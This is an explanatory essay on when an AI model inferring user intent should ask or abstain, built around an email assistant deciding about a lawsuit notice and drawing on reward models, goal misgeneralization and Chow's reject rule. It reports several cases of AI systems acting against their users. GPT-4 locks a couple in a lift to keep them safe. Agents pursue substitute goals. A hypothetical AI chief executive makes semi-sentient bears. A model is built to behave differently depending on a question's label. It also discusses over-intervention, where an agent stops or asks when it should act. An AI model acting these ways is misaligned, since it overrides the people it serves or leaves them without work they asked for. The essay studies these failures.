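# When a system inferring human intent should abstain instead of extrapolating

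## What does it mean to infer intent, and what can a system do when it is unsure?

Inferring intent means estimating what a person wants based on their choices, ratings, instructions or corrections. Designers of AI systems rely on it because few people can write down in advance everything they want from a machine, but almost everyone gives evidence of it through what they pick, undo or complain about. Because this evidence is finite, the system eventually meets a case that the evidence doesn't settle. It can then extrapolate, which means applying the learned preference to a case unlike those it was learned from, or abstain, which means withholding the action it would otherwise take.

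Suppose an email assistant has learned from 2,000 of its user's decisions which messages to delete. Almost everything the user deleted was automated, such as shop newsletters, delivery updates and social media alerts. Then an automated notice arrives saying that the user must keep all messages relating to a lawsuit. Going by the past decisions, the assistant should delete the notice, but hardly any user would want it to.

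### How a system learns what someone prefers

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of evidence about a person's wishes as choices. The person picked one option from a set, and the better an option served their wishes, the more likely they were to pick it. To interpret the choice, a system has to know what the options were and what each would have led to. The paper represents the person's wishes as a reward function, a rule that gives every course of action a score.

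The options are explicit when a person picks one of two chatbot replies, but implicit in a demonstration. Someone who steers a robot around a rug has in effect rejected every other route, including the short one across it. Instructions can also be read as choices. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the robot should infer that it still has somewhere to go. Switching a robot off is likewise a choice against letting it carry on. The weakness of this approach, which Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody observes an implicit set of options, and a system that guesses the set wrongly will draw wrong conclusions from the choice. A user who leaves a deleted message in the bin may have approved of the deletion, or may never have noticed it.

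For comparisons the usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. In the version that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents, each option has a hidden strength p, and the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

Let A be deleting a shop newsletter, with strength 9, and B keeping it, with strength 1. The model then predicts that the user deletes the newsletter 9 times in 10. Researchers mostly work with scores r, the natural logarithms of the strengths, which turn the formula into

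P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The scores here are about 2.2 and 0, and a gap of 2.2 gives the same 90 per cent.

Learning runs this calculation backwards, from decisions to scores. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 decisions concerned shop newsletters and that the user deleted 180 of them. The scores that make those decisions most probable have a gap of 2.2. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes how chatbot developers do the same on a far larger scale. They use a large set of human comparisons between replies to fit a reward model, which scores how good a reply is. They then train the chatbot towards replies that score highly.

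Jeon and colleagues add a coefficient, β, for how reliably the person picks the better option. It multiplies the score gap, so the 90 per cent falls to 75 if β is one half and rises to almost 99 if β is 2. The 180 deletions therefore fit a careless user with a strong preference about as well as a careful user with a mild one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical paper that shares its main title with the 2025 text, notes that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to both scores above would leave every prediction the same. A high score for deletion therefore shows only that deletion beat keeping in the cases at hand, not that deletion is acceptable in any absolute sense. It also carries no information about options that were never compared, such as asking the user. Yet the fitted model will return a score for any message. If it gives most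 weight to whether the sender is automated, the lawsuit notice may well get 90 per cent for deletion, just like a newsletter. Standard reward models give one number per item, and *RewardUQ* criticises them for leaving out the uncertainty that comes from limited feedback.

### Four responses to the notice

The assistant can delete the notice, ask for a missing fact, ask for permission, or do nothing. These options are close to the categories in *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with tools such as mail and file access) should check with the user. The fourth category in *DelegationBench* is narrower than doing nothing, because it covers only refusals for reasons other than missing permission or information, such as when the action is harmful. An assistant may also leave the notice alone because the user is on a flight and cannot answer.

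An agent can ask a user for a fact or for permission, and the two kinds of question are easy to confuse. "Which of the two files named final_report.pdf do you mean?" asks for a fact. "May I permanently delete this file?" asks for permission, which an agent may need even when it knows every fact. In one of Pochampally's scenarios, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a fair reading of the request, but the user has not clearly given permission to delete it permanently.

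When agents in the benchmark stopped to ask, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action." That settled simple permission questions 97.5 per cent of the time, but it was far less reliable for questions that mixed permission with a missing fact, because a "yes" to "May I delete this notice and carry on tidying?" does not tell the assistant which messages the lawsuit covers. The two kinds of question are not always easy to tell apart. Three computer-science students independently labelled the benchmark's 156 scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.54 on whether the agent should act at all and 0.44 on which of the four responses was right. Three annotators are not many, but it is plausible that people can often tell that an agent should stop without agreeing on why.

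A missing fact doesn't always have to come from the user. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three gaps that should make an agent pause. The agent may lack a detail that the operation requires, as when someone says "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah or how much. It may lack authority for a step with large consequences. Or it may be unable to confirm the current situation, in which case the paper recommends one limited check, then a handover to a person if the check fails. The email assistant could search the mailbox for the name of the case before asking anyone.

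They also insist that such a pause blocks only the next step and does not end the task. That is usually sensible, but with the lawsuit notice, pausing on that one message could still do harm. The notice covers other messages, perhaps including automated ones. An assistant that leaves it unread and goes on deleting delivery updates may be destroying records the user has to keep.

### Refusal and suspended judgement

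Writers on language models often use "abstention" more broadly. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the subject, defines it as refusing to answer, whether because the question has no clear answer, the model does not know the answer, or answering would conflict with human values. By this definition, a chatbot that declines to help with a crime is abstaining.

It is better to treat this last ground separately when inferring intent. Suppose the user reads the notice and then orders the assistant to delete every message about the dispute. The user's intent is now clear, so an assistant that declines is refusing, and more evidence about what the user wants would not help it decide whether to refuse. Language models show some sign of the same division internally. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the internal activity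 behind "I don't know" with that behind "I won't" and found that the two differ sharply in a model's final layers. However, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the patterns behind different kinds of abstention partly overlap.

Abstaining also differs from suspending judgement, which philosophers treat as a third state alongside belief and disbelief. Schuster (2025), in *Abstaining machine learning*, examines classifiers, which sort inputs into fixed categories, and describes abstention as an output outside the set of defined answers. For example, a program that sorts photographs of dogs into huskies and labradors may also return "I do not know". According to Schuster, whether it has then suspended judgement depends on how it works. Many such programs first settle on an answer, say husky, and a separate component then checks whether the answer is certain enough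 to release. If such a program abstains, the open question is whether its answer is reliable, not which breed to choose. Other programs learn abstention as one more possible output, with a small penalty, in the same training that teaches them the breeds. Schuster argues that only these come close to suspending judgement.

The owner of the mailbox has little reason to care which design the assistant uses. An assistant may assign a 90 per cent probability to "delete" and still leave the message where it is, and the user mainly cares that the message is still there.

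### What the assistant does not know

The literature divides uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the system collects, and epistemic uncertainty, which is due to missing evidence and could be removed with more data. The user keeps one shop newsletter in ten. If nothing the assistant can observe distinguishes the ones they keep, its uncertainty about the next one is aleatoric. Another thousand decisions would give a more precise estimate of the rate but would not help the assistant predict which newsletters the user will keep. Its uncertainty about the lawsuit notice is epistemic, because the user almost certainly has a firm view about it and the assistant lacks evidence of what that view is.

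Which uncertainty counts as irreducible depends on what a system can observe. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which looks like pure chance until someone measures the exact physical state of the coin. Similarly, if the surviving newsletters all advertised shoes, an assistant could remove much of its "irreducible" uncertainty by reading the subject lines.

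Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the division breaks down for any system that can hold a conversation, because the same uncertainty is irreducible given only what the user has said so far but reducible if the system can ask a follow-up question. Specialists also disagree about how to measure epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the assistant has narrowed matters down to two hypotheses, that this user always deletes legal notices or that this user never does. One school says epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum because the hypotheses contradict each other, while another says there is almost none because only two are left. These are good reasons to distrust a single number labeled "epistemic", but they are less of a problem for the practical use of the distinction, which is to ask what would remove the doubt.

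*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) contains a result that closely fits the email case. Its construction has two regions. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are coin flips. In the other, a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, fixes the label. The training data are the same whatever the bit is, so no amount of them reveals it, and the uncertainty about the second region stays at one bit. A single observation from that region removes it. One well-chosen question can therefore resolve uncertainty that more of the same data never will. If ordinary mail tells the assistant nothing about legal notices, watching its user sort more newsletters won't help it decide what to do with this one.

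In a real mailbox, though, a few legal notices may turn up among the 2,000 messages. Young also covers this case. If one message in 4,000 is such a notice, 2,000 decisions still leave, on average, at least a quarter of the original uncertainty, because a sample of that size has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no legal notices.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system handles in use and those it was trained on. Schuster's example is a classifier that was trained to identify dog breeds from photographs taken in summer and is then given a picture of a dog in snow. The correct breed is still one it was trained on, but that training gives little reason to trust the breed it picks. The shift is harder to spot with the email assistant because the notice comes from an automated sender, as hundreds of deleted messages did, and only its content is new.

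### Two ways to be wrong

Pochampally calls it under-intervention when an assistant acts but should have stopped, and over-intervention when it stops but should have acted, and measures both against the majority view of the three annotators. An assistant can easily avoid either error by making the other more often. An agent that always acted would match the annotators in 46.3 per cent of the scenarios, and one that always asked for permission would match them in 47.7 per cent. Kirchhof and colleagues describe the same two extremes in conversation, where the system either asks so many questions that the user loses interest, or fills the gaps with its own assumptions and answers as though the user had supplied them.

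A needless question and a wrong action seldom do equal harm, and some evaluations hide this. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite earlier work showing that graders of web agents gave the same score, zero, to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card. With the lawsuit notice, a needless question takes a few seconds and may slightly annoy the user. A wrong deletion could leave the user unaware of a legal duty, though the harm is smaller if the message sits in a recoverable trash folder and somebody looks there in time. The confidence the assistant needs before acting depends on the ratio between these harms, and for a shop newsletter the needless question may well be the worse error.

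## When do a person's past choices fail to settle a new case?

The user's 2,000 decisions may fail to settle a new case for at least five reasons. A request may have several readings that the assistant already knows about. A message may be unlike anything the assistant has handled. A message may look familiar even though it separates features that had always occurred together, as the lawsuit notice does. The concept behind the old decisions may no longer apply. Sometimes the user has no settled preference. Asking the user helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

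### Several known readings

Suppose a user types "clear out last week's automated messages". This could mean everything a machine sent, or only the routine mail that nobody needs to read. An automated lawsuit notice fits the first reading but not the second, and the user's past decisions don't show which one they meant.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies the same problem in the written principles that some developers use to train chatbots. Under a rule such as "minimize harm", a model may count only physical injury, or also hurt feelings and damaged reputations. In one example, GPT-4 controlled a lift and had to obey Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. After a passenger mentioned a strict lockdown over a deadly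 virus, a couple insisted on going to the lobby, and the model locked them in the lift to keep them safe. When told that some time had passed, it applied the same law but let them out, reasoning that holding them longer risked more harm than good.

The paper also tests two remedies on 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations, with five models judging whether replies complied with a rule. Rewriting ambiguous rules made the judges agree more, and so did telling them which method of interpretation to use. That makes the system more predictable, but five judges can agree on a reading that whoever wrote the rule never intended.

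Sometimes the rules don't settle a case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on earlier findings that in a large part of the data for training chatbots on stated principles, the principles conflict or none of them is decisive. Whoever labels such a case has to make a further judgement, which the label doesn't record.

Questions work best in cases like this, because the user almost certainly knows the answer. The assistant can list the possible readings and ask, for instance, "Does that include the notice about the lawsuit?"

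### An unfamiliar message

Suppose the user gets a message in a language they have never received mail in, with an attachment in a format the assistant cannot open. The 2,000 decisions provide almost no evidence of how to handle it, but the fitted model will still give it a score.

Systems sometimes fail on strange input in ways that are easy to see and do little damage. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot around a simulated landscape. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This did little damage, since an agent that does nothing or moves at random there usually scores 0 or 1. They also tried replacing the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this bot just as skilfully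 and ran up large negative scores, although it could observe the penalties as it received them.

The email assistant has no equivalent of getting stuck, so it has to detect on its own that the message is new. Asking the user can then help, if the user understands the message better than the assistant. A user who can't read the language either will have to find someone who can.

### Familiar features that have come apart

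The lawsuit notice doesn't look unusual. Almost everything the user deleted was machine-generated and also had no lasting use, so an assistant could have learned to delete based on either trait and made nearly the same 2,000 decisions. Researchers call the resulting failure goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic demonstration. The researchers trained agents by trial and error on 100,000 generated levels of CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently,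 but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points throughout training, and the agents had learned the easier of the two.

To find out what the agents were pursuing, the team made the wall at the end of the level passable. Agents that reached the wall went through it in all 114 trials, which suggests that they had learned to go right rather than to go to the wall. In another experiment, the team placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, and the agents became much better at pursuing it. For the email assistant, 2 per cent would be 40 of the 2,000 decisions, though the same proportion might not be enough.

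Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training method, using ten training runs and 1,000 test episodes for each, and found the same failure. Their agents scored almost the same when the coin was invisible, so they probably earned their points by bumping into it on the way. The original agents may have paid slightly more attention to the coin, since they missed it a little less often than an agent that ignored it would have. In the repeat, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough to make agents seek it anywhere.

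More varied training therefore helps, but someone has to think of the right kind of variety. The CoinRun levels differed in layout and difficulty, but not in where the coin was. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the Covid-19 pandemic that its user, Alice, likes to meet friends in restaurants. It keeps booking tables even after she comes to prefer video calls. Few people assembling its training data would have thought to include a pandemic.

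Even evidence that distinguishes the goals may not be enough. In another of their games, agents earned points for apples and none for shields, which were useful only against monsters. Agents trained on short episodes, where monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters had gone. They had picked up some apples in training and had never earned a point for a shield, but valuing shields too highly had barely lowered their scores.

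*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines which goal a system ends up with. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Most of the agents learned to seek one object and then another. Every agent was then tested on 276 pairs of objects, including some with a colour or shape that no agent had met in training. Bradley-Terry-style scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of the others. The agents had therefore acquired fairly consistent preferences about objects they had never had to compare in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second.

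In an earlier maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent that had learned to find a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, favouring colour over shape. Guessing which feature a system has picked up is therefore risky, although Brown and Young could predict their agents' preferences quite well from the agents' training history.

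In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a starker split in a language model. They first trained it to play two characters: "Alice", who answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, and "Bob", who does the reverse. They then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions differed only in their label. The result shows that a system can improve on the cases its developers check while getting worse on the rest. It doesn't show how often such splits arise by themselves, because the researchers built the model to behave this way.

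*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests whether training can prevent goal misgeneralization by concentrating on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of what it could achieve. The paper also checks that agents that still score badly are pursuing a substitute goal and have not just lost their skills. In one game, where an agent can reach at most three chests, carrying more than three keys suggests that it has come to value keys for their own sake.

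Asking about the lawsuit notice would settle the matter, but an assistant that takes the notice for an ordinary automated message has no reason to ask. Teaching it to ask more often isn't a complete answer, because a system can also learn to ask needless questions. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about sums, each with two unknown quantities that the model had to ask for. When they then gave it sums with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

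### A concept that no longer applies

Suppose a user has always sorted mail into messages from people and messages from machines. Then a friend sets up an AI assistant that writes a chatty weekly update from the friend's calendar and photographs, and sends it out without the friend ever reading it. The update doesn't clearly belong in either category, and the user may have to think about whether they want it.

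Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls this model splintering: concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another, usually more detailed one. Value splintering follows when a preference that depended on those concepts no longer gives a clear answer. This happens when there are several natural ways to carry the preference over to the new model, and they give different answers in cases that actually come up. More detail alone doesn't cause it. If the assistant starts to distinguish newsletters from delivery updates and the user deletes both, the old preference carries over.

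Stuart Armstrong, in *Beyond the human training distribution*, gives the example of an AI chief executive that has learned from good and bad business decisions to raise the company's share price. It switches the company to making semi-sentient teddy bears, partly from cloned human brain tissue, and hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public is appalled, the government bans further production and the company closes. But, as the AI had planned from the start, the shareholders now own the only such bears in existence, which bring them status and turn out to be excellent companions.

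Armstrong finds two splinterings in the story. The first is that the AI has separated the shareholders' benefit from the share price. People could judge this fairly well by comparing what the bears are worth to their owners with what the shares have lost. The second is whether anyone should make such bears, which is harder to judge because few people have ever considered it. Armstrong expects readers to want more information and more time, and says their verdict may depend on which analogy occurs to them first, such as pets or servants. The share price seems closer to the CoinRun problem, since two things that used to go together no longer do, and the shareholders can say which one they care about. The question of whether to make the bears may have no answer until somebody works one out.

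Legal philosophers have discussed a similar problem since the 1950s. H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Caputo (2024) explains in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* that Hart thought such a rule has a settled core of meaning, which covers cars, and a penumbra of disputed cases, such as bicycles and roller skates. Hart called this feature of language open texture. A judge can simply apply the rule to core cases but has to use discretion in the penumbra and consider, for instance, whether the council was worried about fast traffic. Each ruling becomes a precedent, and over time the precedents clarify what the rule means.

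One of Caputo's examples complicates this division by showing that a case can clearly fit the words of a rule but not its purpose. An ambulance on its way to a heart attack is clearly a vehicle, yet hardly anyone would want to keep it out of the park. The lawsuit notice is in the same position, since it is plainly an automated message.

Writers on AI have drawn different lessons from Hart. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) cites Hart's warning against becoming preoccupied with the penumbra and argues that legal AI should first become reliable in the core. *Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes that software could check the form of an argument about a disputed case, even if it cannot check the conclusion. For example, it could check whether a court weighing constitutional rights has discussed all the rights affected. *Metis AI* (2026) points out that open texture can arise without high stakes or a second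 party, as when one person decides whether a private project has made "reasonable progress" under the terms of a grant.

A judge generally has to decide the case and can't ask the council what it meant, but an email assistant can usually ask the user who made the rule. If it asks about the friend's updates, the user's answer would be closer to making a new rule than to reporting what the old one meant all along, so the user may need time and some facts, such as whether the friend would mind. The assistant can then treat the answer as a precedent for similar mail. Caputo suggests collecting such rulings in advance by having a language model generate examples of a principle and asking people which ones match their understanding of it. Nobody had tested the idea when Caputo proposed it, and Caputo worries that a model would mostly produce examples near the principle's core, where people need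 them least. Armstrong would rather have AI systems learn to extend concepts safely by themselves, an approach called concept extrapolation.

### No settled preference

A photo service sends the user automated "memories", some of which show a former partner. The user has deleted some and kept others, with no apparent pattern. The user may not know what they want, even though the messages are familiar and unambiguous.

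In experiments published in 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Both are worth about $3.95 on average. Many people chose the safer bet but demanded a higher price to sell the riskier one. The usual explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize. Psychologists who followed up this work concluded that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of recalling one they already have.

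This is a problem for learning scores from choices, because no single score for each bet can produce both answers. A standard model fitted to the photo messages will represent the user as having a hidden preference and following it carelessly. More data will make the estimate of that preference more precise, even though the preference may not exist.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the assumption that preferences adequately represent what people value. It proposes aligning AI systems with standards appropriate to their social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. The email assistant could then rely on the standards of its role when the user's preferences don't settle what to do. A good human secretary who was unsure how an employer felt about old photographs would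 leave them where they were. The proposal helps less when a good secretary might equally well do either of two things, and standards such as "be considerate" have an open texture of their own.

The user will probably answer a question about the photographs, but the answer may depend a lot on the wording or on the user's mood that day. An assistant that takes it as a standing instruction and deletes the whole collection has treated a passing choice as a settled one. Keeping the photographs at least lets the user decide later.

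### What makes a precedent sound

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) uses an old definition of a precedent as an earlier case that may serve as an example or rule for later ones. Several rules may fit the earlier cases equally well, and judges then choose among them on grounds such as justice or policy. An assistant that makes this choice itself is guessing what its user cares about.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose work Caputo also discusses, values agreement on outcomes without agreement on reasons, because it lets people with incompatible values accept the same ruling and get on with their lives. The user and the email assistant agreed in this way for 2,000 messages, with the user getting rid of things they would never need and the assistant getting rid of things that machines had sent. That worked until a message arrived for which the two reasons led to different decisions.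 A sound precedent has to settle the new case for the right reasons, so the reasons for the old decisions matter as well as their outcomes.

A flight-booking example from Shah and colleagues shows how wrong the reasons can be while every outcome is right. An assistant learns how Alice chooses flights by fitting three weights:

score = a × cost + b × stops + c × night

Here "night" is 1 for a night flight and 0 for a day flight. Alice's true weights are −1 on price, −5 on stops and −3 on night, so she dislikes all three. She has twice chosen a non-stop night flight over flights with one stop. The first time, hers cost 7, and the others were a night flight at 4 and a day flight at 8. The assistant settles on the weights 1, −5 and 2, which would mean that Alice likes paying more and flying at night. These weights still reproduce both of her choices, because under either set, avoiding the stop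 outweighs the differences in price and time of day.

Suppose Alice now has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight at 4 and a night flight at 9. Her true weights give them scores of −4 and −12, so she prefers the day flight. The assistant's weights give them scores of 4 and 11. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap of 7 means a 99.9 per cent probability that she chooses the night flight, so the assistant would book the wrong flight despite its perfect record.

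Its confidence measures how strongly the learned weights favour one option, regardless of whether they are Alice's weights. Langosco and colleagues found the same thing in CoinRun. Their agents included a component that estimated future reward, and the team compared its estimates for 950 images, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference.

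Past decisions can support an action in a new case only if they include some for which the rival explanations predict different choices. Suppose the user once took an automated tax demand out of the bin. Someone who wanted to get rid of all automated mail would have left it there, so this decision is evidence against that explanation. It would be much weaker evidence if the user had taken the tax demand out by accident.

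## How confident must a system be before it acts?

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, worked out in papers from 1957 and 1970 exactly how the confidence a system needs depends on the penalty for its mistakes. Chow gave the machine a reject option, which let it decline to answer for a stated penalty.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong action costs c, abstaining costs d and a right action costs nothing. For the email assistant, abstaining here means asking the user, whose answer settles the matter. Let p be the probability that the action the assistant favours is right. Acting goes wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is c × (1 − p), while asking costs d in every case. Acting is therefore at least as good as asking when

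c × (1 − p) ≤ d

Dividing by c and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − d/c

The assistant should act only if the probability of error is at most d/c. Losses add across messages, so choosing the option with the lower expected loss for each message also minimizes the expected total.

Suppose asking a question carries a loss of 2, wrongly deleting a shop newsletter a loss of 5, and wrongly deleting the lawsuit notice a loss of 100. The assistant then needs to be at least 60 per cent confident (1 − 2/5) to delete the newsletter and 98 per cent confident (1 − 2/100) to delete the notice. If it is 90 per cent confident about both, deleting the newsletter has an expected loss of 0.5, which is less than the loss from asking, but deleting the notice has an expected loss of 10. The assistant should delete the newsletter and ask about the notice.

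*Reject Options and Confidence Measures for kNN Classifiers* (Dalitz, 2009) reaches the same threshold from the trade-off between errors and abstentions. At the 60 per cent threshold, acting on a newsletter has a 40 per cent chance of being a mistake. Asking about ten such newsletters carries a total penalty of 20 and prevents four mistakes on average, which would also have carried a total penalty of 20. Asking about newsletters above the threshold would add a larger penalty than it prevented.

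When a system has only two possible actions, the more likely one is right at least half the time. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri point out in *Learning with Rejection* that such a system has no reason to abstain if the penalty for abstaining is at least half the penalty for an error. If the penalty for asking a question were 3, the assistant should never ask about a newsletter.

When some mistakes are more harmful than others, the assistant works out the expected harm of each action and asks only if the least harmful one is worse than asking a question. Leaving the notice alone may then be less harmful than asking.

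### Coverage and selective risk

A system that abstains more often makes fewer mistakes but leaves more work for its user. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) describes this trade-off in terms of coverage, the share of cases on which the system acts, and selective risk, the average loss on those cases. The risk-coverage curve shows how selective risk changes with coverage as the confidence threshold for acting moves.

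You can work out the curve by hand by listing some past messages in order of the assistant's confidence, highest first. Each row of the table below assumes that the assistant acts on every message down to that row and asks about the rest. The ten messages are made up, and each wrong action counts as a loss of 1.

| Message | Confidence | Favoured action | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
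| Delivery update | 99% | right | 10% | 0 |
| Social media alert | 97% | right | 20% | 0 |
| Delivery update | 95% | right | 30% | 0 |
| Shop newsletter | 92% | right | 40% | 0 |
| Lawsuit notice | 90% | wrong | 50% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Shop newsletter | 88% | right | 60% | 1/6 = 17% |
| Event reminder | 80% | right | 70% | 1/7 = 14% |
| Photo "memory" | 70% | wrong | 80% | 2/8 = 25% |
| Tax demand | 62% | right | 90% | 2/9 = 22% |
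| Friend's AI-written update | 55% | wrong | 100% | 3/10 = 30% |

If the assistant asked about everything below the fourth row, it would make no mistakes but would ask six questions. The risk doesn't rise steadily after that, because the lawsuit notice is a confident mistake near the top of the list. Researchers often summarise the curve by averaging the selective risks, which gives 0.13 here. A confidence score that ranked the three mistakes last would lower the average to 0.06.

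Selective risk is an average, so it can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the lawsuit notice counts as a loss of 100 and the other two mistakes as 5 each. The selective risk jumps from 0 to 20 when the assistant acts on the notice. Two rows later it falls to about 14 because the next two decisions are correct, even though the notice is still gone.

El-Yaniv and Wiener also ask whether a system can guarantee no mistakes and still act on some cases. Their system keeps every rule that fits all the training examples and acts only where those rules agree. As long as the true rule is among them, the system never errs. Two such rules, "delete automated mail" and "delete mail of no lasting use", disagree about the lawsuit notice, so the assistant would ask, even if it strongly favoured one of them.

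If the number of candidate rules is finite, the share of cases on which this strategy abstains shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples. No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can achieve higher coverage. With infinitely many candidates, the guarantee on coverage can disappear. For linear classifiers, which separate two categories with a straight boundary, El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a case in which any learner that must never err has to abstain on everything. The method also assumes that the past decisions contain no noise. A user who keeps one newsletter in ten for no discernible reason breaks that assumption, because there may be no rule that fits all of their decisions.

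### Fixing the cost, the risk or the coverage

Chow's rule needs values for c and d, which can be hard to provide. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares it with two alternatives. Designers can cap selective risk and seek the highest coverage within that cap, or they can set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. The paper proves that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, in which the system estimates the expected loss from acting on each case, acts if this is below a threshold and abstains if it is above.

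The best plan always acts on the safest messages first. If a plan had the system act on a risky message and ask about an equally common but safer one, swapping the two would reduce the risk without changing coverage, so that plan could not be the best. The three approaches differ only in where they stop. If many messages carry exactly the same risk, the system may have to act on a random share of them to meet its target.

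Setting a cost works when people can measure errors and abstentions in the same unit, such as money. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when the two have different physical units. An email user may find it just as hard to compare a few seconds of attention with a breach of a legal duty. A cap on risk works when someone has already decided on a tolerable error rate, such as 2 per cent, and there are enough past cases to check it. A minimum coverage works when human time is limited. NIST, the US standards agency, describes this problem in automated character recognition, where people have to type in whatever the software rejects. A user who gets 100 messages a day and will answer five questions needs 95 per cent coverage.

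The two alternatives can also work with less information than Chow's formula, which requires actual probabilities when applied directly. They require only a score that ranks messages from safest to riskiest, because designers can adjust the threshold on past cases until it meets the target.

Even ranking cases can go wrong if the ranking relies on the classifier's own score. In an example from Cortes and colleagues, a classifier splits a line into two categories at one point, and its score grows with distance from that point. The cases it should reject lie beyond a second point, off to one side. Rejecting low scores instead removes a band around the first point, so no threshold on the score picks out the right cases.

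The three approaches lead to the same kind of rule but give different results when the mix of cases changes. Under Chow's rule, the required confidence depends only on the costs. Under a 95 per cent coverage target, an assistant that received 20 legal notices among 100 messages could ask about only five and would have to act on the other 15. A cap on average risk has a similar weakness. If the cap is 5 per cent and half the messages carry a 1 per cent risk of error, the assistant can act on the other half even if each carries a 9 per cent risk, because the average is still 5 per cent. Neither the coverage target nor the cap gives much protection against rare but serious mistakes.

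### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar ones

Chow assumed that every character belonged to a known category, so the only reason to abstain was doubt about which one. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, in which a system abstains because a case is too unlike its training data.

Ambiguity can come from the data, as with the newsletters the user keeps for no visible reason. It can also come from a model too simple for the real pattern, such as one that can only draw a straight boundary where the true one curves. More data of the same kind solves neither problem. Novelty arises because no training set covers every situation, circumstances change, sensors break, or somebody designs an input to fool the system.

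A system can assign a high probability to a label even when the new case is unlike any it has seen. One method that Dalitz describes finds the k most similar past cases and uses the share with a given label as the probability of that label. If the user deleted nine of the ten most similar messages, an assistant using this method would be 90 per cent confident that it should delete the new one, even if none of the ten is much like it. To catch such cases, designers can add a second threshold, on the average distance between the new case and its neighbours.

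Dalitz explains that adding an "unknown" category doesn't work, because the training data cannot show what unknown cases will look like. One example is a broken symbol in a Greek chant book from 1847. Software that classifies each fragment separately divides all the probability among the symbols it knows, leaving none for the possibility that the fragment isn't a whole symbol.

The kinds of case a system can detect depend on what its model represents. According to Hendrickx and colleagues, a model that learns only how inputs relate to answers can support ambiguity rejection, while one that learns only what typical inputs look like can support novelty rejection. A model of inputs and answers together can support both, but it is hard to estimate when the inputs have many features. They also stress that test data must include the kinds of case a system is supposed to reject. Developers who test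 an email assistant only on ordinary mail won't find out whether it stops for a strange message.

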